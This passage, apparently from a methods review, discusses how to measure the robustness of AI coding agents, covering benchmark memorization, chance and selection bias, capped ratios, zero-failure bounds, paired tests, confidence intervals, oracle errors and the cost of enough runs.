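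Without a search, most models hardly react to changes in form. Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EVALOOOP*, gave 13 models short programming tasks in capital letters, with added labels such as "Task:", or with wordy instructions around them. The score of GPT-4.1 stayed between 74.3% and 77.5%. Two older open models had opposite weaknesses:

| Model | Original | Capitals | Added labels | Wordy instructions |
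|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-coder-7b | 64.6% | 29.1% | 1.1% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 76.2% | 75.9% | 75.1% | 54.5% |

A tester who used only one kind of change could therefore have ranked either model above the other, depending on the change. Neither model was working as an agent.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) tested coding agents with requests like those users write. In a sample of 718 real requests, 87% were in casual language, while 94% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and Pro were formal. Real requests also left out much more information. The researchers rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble real requests, and the resolve rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 points.

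They then varied style and content separately. Style alone had only small effects, which differed between models. Content mattered more. Stating the desired behaviour in a bug report raised success by about 8 points, while steps to reproduce the bug and details of the environment made no measurable difference. A tester who rewords a request to sound more natural and drops a sentence may therefore be measuring the effect of the missing information instead of the wording.

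### Familiar patterns or harder code

Mahmud and colleagues argue that if superficial changes affect an agent, its model may rely on surface patterns in code rather than an understanding of what it does. But a change that preserves behaviour can still make code harder to understand. People also take longer to follow a `for` loop expanded into seven lines, and they search for error messages too. An engineer might also score a few points lower on the same rewritten repositories.

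Some changes can help to tell the two explanations apart:

| Change | Effect on a human reader | What a loss of success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys, dead code, rewritten loops | Makes the code harder to read or search | Either explanation |
| Meaningless names | Makes the code harder to read | Either explanation |
| New names that are equally clear | Little | Reliance on the familiar names |
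| Methods in a different order | Little | Reliance on the familiar order |
| A refactoring and its reverse, tested separately | One of the two should help | Reliance on the familiar form, if both cause a loss |
| The same change on old and new tasks | The same for both | Memory of the old tasks, if only these suffer |

The experiment with decoys and rewritten loops can't distinguish between the explanations, because every version combined three transformations. Even its renaming rule falls under two rows of the table, since it replaces a variable's name with a synonym if it finds a suitable one and otherwise with five random letters. Drăgoi's changes, which used clear names and shuffled methods, are better suited to the question, and they caused no measurable loss.

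Zhu and colleagues tried the reverse of four refactorings on four tasks. Success fell whether the refactorings were applied or reversed, which is hard to explain if the edits only made the code more difficult. However, four tasks are very few, and the selection of tasks may also explain the result, because the researchers used only tasks that an agent had already solved in their original form. If success depends partly on accidents of how the code is written, those originals probably suit the agent unusually well, and any change will tend to lower success. Mahmud and colleagues also selected tasks that Opus 4.5 had solved. Testers could avoid this problem by choosing tasks regardless of whether an agent can solve them.

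The comparison of old and new tasks comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They first tested how much of SWE-bench Verified four models had memorized by giving them only a task's identifier and parts of the issue text. Each model produced details that were not in the prompt, such as the names of the affected files, for more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the actual patch or tests for more than 18%.

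The researchers then reworded the issues, renamed the projects' own files and symbols, reordered the definitions and rewrote the code near the bug. They ran the test suite on each reordered or rewritten repository to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked. Resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change. On tasks created after the models' release, the same changes did not lower the resolve rate, although the agents still had to do more work.

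The new names were sometimes less clear than the old ones. For example, Django's `QuerySet`, which represents a database query, could become `LedgerSuite`. If less clear names were the whole explanation, renaming should have hurt performance on the new tasks too. The comparison therefore favours memory as an explanation, but the new tasks may also differ in how sensitive they are to renaming.

An agent can remember particular tasks without relying on surface patterns in general. If it remembers a fix to `QuerySet`, it loses that advantage when the name changes, but it may still reason well about code it has never seen. The results on new tasks suggest that the agents can do this at some extra cost. They don't rule out a dependence on common coding habits, because a new issue can arise in old, familiar code.

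If memorization causes most of the loss, a score on well-known public projects overstates how well the agent will do on a company's private code. If the loss occurs because the changed code is harder to read, the company can help the agent by making its own code more readable, which will also help its developers.

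## Telling a robustness failure from chance

Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on the original form of a task and 20 times on rewritten forms before drawing conclusions about the rewriting. Many testers run each form once and treat a pass followed by a failure as proof that the change did the damage. The argument against this has four steps:

1. An agent solves some tasks only some of the time, even when nothing about the task changes.
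2. A tester changes the request, the code or a tool's output, runs the agent once and sees it fail.
3. The agent might have failed that run without the change.
4. The failure therefore doesn't show that the change caused it.

Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, and the change has no effect. If the agent attempts each version of each task once, it will solve the original but fail the changed version on about 42 tasks (21%). The reverse will happen on about 42 others, but a tester looking for failures may not count them.

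A pass followed by a failure is still some evidence that the change lowered the success rate. If the change halved the rate to 35%, this pattern would appear in 45.5% of tasks instead of 21%. Seeing it once therefore multiplies the odds of such an effect by about 2.2, which is enough reason to investigate but not enough to conclude that the effect is real.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, one of professional office work and one of work across many software applications. Each model attempted every task once unchanged and once with each of 12 kinds of change, such as a missing instruction or a wrong tool description. The paper attributes any difference between a changed run and the unchanged run to the change, but with only one run of each, the difference could be due to chance. The averages are much better evidence of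 an effect, because all ten models scored lower with the changes on both benchmarks. If the changes had no effect, each average would have been about as likely to rise as to fall.

### Keeping only the tasks an agent has solved

Testers often drop the tasks an agent can't solve, since a change can't worsen its results on those. If they choose which tasks to keep from a single run without the change, some will be tasks the agent solved by luck, and it will fail some of those next time with or without the change.

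Take 100 tasks, of which the agent always solves 50 and solves the other 50 with a probability of 0.4. A clean run solves 50 of the first group and about 20 of the second, so the tester keeps 70 tasks. If the agent attempts these 70 again, completely unchanged, it solves the same 50 and about 8 of the 20. That is 58 of 70, or 83%, so a loss of 17% appears with no change at all. In general, for tasks with success probabilities $p$, the expected success rate on the second run is

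$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = \frac{(1^2+0.4^2)/2}{(1+0.4)/2} = \frac{0.58}{0.70} \approx 0.83$$

The square is there because a task must pass twice, once to be selected and again to count as a success. The false loss disappears only if the agent solves each task either every time or never.

The same selection can make a useless fix look good. In this example, the agent fails 30 tasks in the clean run, all from the uncertain group. If a developer reruns those 30 with a new prompt that has no effect, the agent will still solve about 12 of them.

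Researchers can correct for this by rerunning the selected tasks without the change and comparing the changed runs with that 83%, excluding the run used for selection from the results.

Chance could also explain some of the failures that Xu and colleagues studied more closely. They read all 30 pairs of runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the unchanged task but failed the changed one, and found no sign of doubt in 27 of the failed runs. Twenty of the pairs come from the benchmark of software applications, on which the model had solved 7 of 25 unchanged tasks. Each of those seven tasks was changed in 12 ways, and the model failed 20 of the 84 changed versions, or 24%. If it had a 76% chance of solving each of the seven tasks, changed or not, it would have solved all seven unchanged tasks 15% of the time. The outcomes alone therefore don't show how many of the 20 failures the changes caused.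 The trajectories give some further evidence. In 13 of the 30 failures, the model's first error was to carry a corrupted value forward, and where that value came from the altered input, the link to the change is fairly direct.

Selection also distorts comparisons between models. In *ProductWebBench* (2026), which tests whether websites keep working as agents change them, each model's figures cover only the tasks that model completed, so the paper compares two models only on tasks both completed.

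### Ratios that cannot exceed 1

Rabanser and colleagues cap their robustness ratios at 1, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, gives the same formulas. Because of the cap, chance can pull the average score below 1, by an amount that is easy to underestimate.

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of the airline test's 26 tasks, with or without the change, and runs once each way. It solves 15.6 tasks per run on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. If it solves 14 normally and 18 with the change, the ratio is 1.29, which counts as 1. If it solves 18 normally and 14 with the change, the ratio is 0.78. These two results are equally likely, and their average is 0.89. Over all possible results the average is about 0.92, so an agent that the change doesn't affect appears to lose 8%. With five runs each way, the average is about 0.96. The bias is smaller if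 the agent always or never solves some of the tasks.

Without the cap, the average ratio is about 1.03, slightly too high, because a baseline that is low by chance raises the ratio more than one that is high by chance lowers it. The plain difference between the two success rates has neither problem, since it averages zero when the change has no effect.

Chance can only have lowered the scores for tool failures, so this bias doesn't undermine Rabanser and colleagues' finding that most models scored near the maximum when tools failed. The bias may explain part of the lower scores for reworded requests. But if both ratios come from similar numbers of runs, it probably doesn't explain why those scores fell below the scores for tool failures.

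### Runs without a single failure

An agent that has passed every run so far may still fail too often. If its true failure rate is $f$ and its runs are independent, it gets through $n$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $f$ at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

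| Runs, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests running a test 10 to 50 times and requires every run to succeed when the task is safety-critical. An agent that fails 5% of the time would still have a 60% chance of passing ten runs in a row.

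Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 runs if none fails, and about 470 if one does. An agent with a 0.5% failure rate, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so a tester will usually need more runs even for a good agent.

Running one request 300 times puts a bound on the failure rate for that request. If the runs are instead 300 different requests drawn at random from a team's work, they bound the average failure rate for that kind of work but reveal little about any single request.

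### Deterministic decoding

One proposal is to remove chance by running the agent's model in a deterministic mode, with tools that always return the same output. The agent would then produce the same trajectory every time it ran the same task, so a tester could run each form of a task once and be certain that any difference came from the change to the task.

The proposal does not account for the change in the prompt's text, which alters the scores the model computes for possible next tokens. Sooner or later, two nearly tied tokens swap ranks, and the agent follows a different path from there. That path may succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the change.

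Suppose a request can be worded in 100 equally clear ways, and a deterministic agent succeeds with 60 of them. A tester picks one wording at random as the original and another as the rewording. In 24% of such pairs, the original passes and the rewording fails, and in another 24% the reverse happens. The agent's result for a given wording doesn't vary between runs, but one pair is still a single sample from the possible wordings.

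*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) gives some support to this view, although its tests include text classification and don't involve coding agents. No type of change in its experiments was systematically harder than the others, and even swapping spaces for tabs had much the same effect as other changes. The paper suggests that different perturbations may be different ways of adding noise.

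Determinism also makes repeated clean runs useless as a control, because they all give the same result even if an extra blank line might reverse it. A deterministic agent needs a control with neutral edits, such as several changes of spacing, to measure how often such edits change the result.

If a fixed system always passes on the original input and always fails on the changed version, the change did cause that failure. Sometimes that is all anyone needs to know. A user who sends exactly the changed input will get the failure. If the agent deleted a database, its developers have a defect to investigate, however rare it is, and a failure they can replay is much easier to investigate than one that comes and goes.

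But the fact concerns one input. It doesn't show that rewording harms the agent in general, because other rewordings may turn failures into successes just as often. It also gives no way to tell whether a repair works. Adding a sentence to the agent's instructions changes the path the agent takes, so the failure may disappear even if the sentence is useless. To check the repair, a developer has to measure how often the agent fails across many similar inputs, before and after the change.

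### When a fault-injection test supports its conclusion

Even a well-measured failure rate can support the wrong conclusion. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined a common claim about fault injection, that an agent relied on false information despite evidence against it. This is true of a run only if the evidence reached the agent before it used the false information.

Researchers built 120 cases from τ-bench's airline and retail tasks and ran five models on them, for 1,191 runs with faults. In one kind of fault, a tool reports that it has changed a flight booking when it hasn't. The agent can discover this by reading the booking again. A case qualifies only if some record contradicts the false report and the agent could read that record with its normal tools before relying on the report. The researchers then checked whether the agent did read it in time in each run.

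In the first repetition of the booking fault, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. The timing of the evidence divides those runs very unevenly:

| When the agent saw the true booking | Runs | Relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the report | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

The overall figure of 72% shows how far the false report spread, but agents that had seen the evidence in time ignored it in only 30% of runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the report in every run but never saw the true booking, so its results can't show how it treats contrary evidence. Failing to check an important booking is also a fault, but a different one with a different remedy. When the researchers removed a cue that prompted agents to read the booking again, reliance on the false report rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115.

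Chance also affects the timing of the evidence. In 11 of 89 sets of repeated runs, which covered three of the models, the timing changed category even though the model and the fault were the same. A tester therefore has to read each trajectory to find out what the agent saw, because it can't be inferred from the design of the test.

He and colleagues also injected faults only into tasks that the model had first solved cleanly. This selection doesn't create a false loss, because they count how often agents rely on the fault and don't compare success rates before and after the injection. But the results apply only to tasks the models could solve at least once.

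### Paired runs and clean controls

In a paired design, the agent attempts the same tasks with and without the change, and the tester compares the results task by task. The benefit is that differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives a formula for the variance $V$ of the average difference. For $n$ tasks, it can be written as

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_0\sigma_1\right)$$

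where $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations of the results without and with the change, and the correlation $\rho$ measures how closely the two sides rise and fall together. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance on half of 100 tasks and a 10% chance on the rest. Each side has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the correlation is 0.64. The standard error of the difference is then 4.2 percentage points, compared with 7.1 if the tester used different tasks on each side.

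The remaining 4.2 points come from variation between runs of the same task, which pairing doesn't remove. Only more runs or more tasks will reduce it.

Pairing also requires that everything except the change being tested is the same on both sides. Jarmak's list of what must match includes the repository revision, dependencies, permissions, time limits and scoring. She abandoned the pairing in one of her own experiments because one side had used a transformed repository under the same task label. In a robustness test, the transformed repository may be the change being tested, but a different time limit would invalidate the comparison.

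For pass-or-fail results, the usual paired test is McNemar's, which uses only the tasks whose result differs. In the example of 200 tasks, 42 losses and 42 gains are no evidence of harm. With 42 losses and only 20 gains, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Extra runs without the change serve as a control. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) used this control to test agents that operate a desktop. In the control, each agent attempted every task three times in the same environment. In the comparison, two of the three runs used environments with cosmetic differences. Claude succeeded in all three runs on 61.2% of tasks in the control and 55.7% in the comparison, a significant drop. GPT-5's drop from 45.4% to 41.6% was not significant, and Kimi's rate hardly changed. Most of Claude's failures also occur without the cosmetic differences, but without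 the control, a reader might have blamed those differences for every task that Claude failed at least once.

Small drops often lie within the noise. *Bench2Robust* (2026) tested seven models on ten sets of tasks and found a loss in 69 of the 70 combinations. It puts the noise on its smallest sets, of 50 to 114 tasks, at 5 to 7 points, so several of the individual losses could be due to chance, though the overall pattern clearly isn't. Testers can also mistake chance for a failure when they search many comparisons for significant ones. Twelve kinds of change and ten models make 120 comparisons, of which about six would pass a 5% significance test even if none of the changes had any effect.

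### Intervals and reporting

*SWE Atlas* reported margins of error that were too narrow because it treated repeated runs of the same task as independent. The effect of assuming independence can be large, as in *ProductWebBench*, where something that had worked before stopped working in 73 of 674 cases (10.8%). The 95% interval would be 8.7% to 13.4% if the cases were independent, but grouping them by task widens it to 6.8% to 15.6%. The 674 cases contain about as much information as 190 independent ones.

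A common way to calculate the wider interval is to draw whole tasks at random, with replacement, and include all of a task's runs each time it is drawn. The tester recalculates the result for thousands of such samples and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of those results. In a paired test, each draw has to include the task's runs from both sides of the comparison.

Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes a reporting standard for language models in software engineering. Under the standard, researchers would separately report the average result, how much results vary between runs, and how precisely they measured the average. More runs make the average more precise without making the agent's results vary less. The standard also covers the number of runs, the stopping rule, the exact model and settings, and the tokens used.

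For pass-or-fail results, Ortin recommends the Wilson interval over the simpler textbook formula. After 20 successes in 20 runs, the textbook formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the agent could never fail, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

Under Ortin's procedure, the tester does a minimum number of runs, then continues until the interval is narrow enough or the token budget runs out. In a demonstration on 164 short programming problems, the minimum was 30 runs of the whole set and the target was an interval no more than one percentage point wide. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite met the target after the minimum 30 runs, while the less steady Qwen2.5-Coder needed 67. Neither model was working as an agent, and the temperature was deliberately high, at 2.0. Stopping early can make a nominal 95% interval somewhat less reliable than 95%, so Ortin advises assessing the stopping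 rule and the interval together. Stopping as soon as a difference looks significant would be much worse, because it favours lucky results.

*AgentAssay* (2026) uses such intervals to give one of three verdicts. A test passes if the whole interval is above the required success rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. In its worked example, the required rate is 85% and the interval from 50 runs has a lower limit of 78.9%, so the verdict is inconclusive.

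### Oracles that vary

The oracle can add variation of its own. A flaky test is one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for example because it depends on timing. If an oracle rejects a share $a$ of correct results and accepts a share $b$ of wrong ones, an agent with a true success rate of $p$ appears to have a rate of

$$p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b$$

If the error rates $a$ and $b$ are the same with and without the change, the measured loss is the true loss multiplied by $1-a-b$. With $a$ at 5% and $b$ at 10%, a true loss of 10 points is measured as 8.5.

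If the change affects the oracle as well as the agent, the measured score can fall even when the agent performs no worse. For example, a slow tool may leave less time for the tests, so that correct patches time out. Model judges can have the same problem. He and colleagues compared automatic judges with human reviewers on whether an agent had relied on an injected fault. One judge wrongly reported reliance in 5 of 32 clean runs, but in 16 of 20 runs where a fault was present and the agent had not relied on it. The judge seems to have mistaken the presence of a fault for reliance on it. More runs would have made the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

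Testers may also use a model to check that a rewritten program still behaves like the original. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, gave models 226 faulty refactorings from Java editors. GPT-5.4 recognised 93.8% of them on the first attempt, and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B recognised 80.5%. Because every case was faulty, these figures don't show how often the models would reject a sound refactoring. The programs were also short, with at most 28 lines. If the model missed a fault, a change that looked harmless would make the agent's task harder or impossible, and the tester would blame the agent for failing.

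Checking an oracle takes little compute compared with running an agent, because it requires no new agent runs. The tester can save each patch and run the test suite on it several times, or give a judge the same trajectory repeatedly. A person should also check a sample of results with and without the change, to catch oracle errors that depend on it.

### Robustness as a probability, and its price

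Rabanser and colleagues suggest stating pass criteria as rates, such as success in at least 95% of runs. For valid input in another form, a claim of robustness then has to name the tasks, the set of changes and the largest acceptable loss. If $p_i$ is the probability that the agent solves task $i$ unchanged, and $q_i$ the probability that it solves the task after a change drawn from that set, the average loss over $N$ tasks is

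$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - q_i)$$

The agent is robust within a margin $\delta$ if the 95% upper limit for $\Delta$ is below $\delta$, which is the same idea as Drăgoi's equivalence test.

An invalid input has no unchanged version with the same correct response to compare against, so the robustness claim is about the response itself. For the request to edit the missing `billing/tax.py`, the claim might be that the agent asks for clarification or makes an obvious repair in at least 95% of runs.

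The table estimates how many runs each of four such claims requires. The last two rows count runs on both sides of the comparison. They assume that the change does no harm, that the tester wants an 80% chance of showing this, and that results vary about as much as in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment.

| Claim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| The agent mishandles one input less than 5% of the time | 59, all correct |
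| The agent mishandles one input less than 1% of the time | 299, all correct |
| One kind of change costs less than 5 points on average | About 1,100 |
| One kind of change costs less than 2 points on average | About 7,000 |

At 65 cents per run for ABTest's small models, the 7,000 runs would cost about $4,500, and larger models would cost more. Testers can reuse the clean runs for other kinds of change, which nearly halves the cost of each additional kind. Cost may explain why thorough designs often aren't run. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes a test with 50 clean and 50 changed runs on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 5,000 runs for one kind of change, and says nobody has run it.

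Testing in two stages needs fewer runs. The tester first runs many changed inputs once each, as ABTest does, and picks out the suspicious cases. The tester then runs each of these cases several more times, both with and without the change. The final count must exclude the original failures, because the tester selected the cases for having failed, and including those failures would exaggerate the loss caused by the change.
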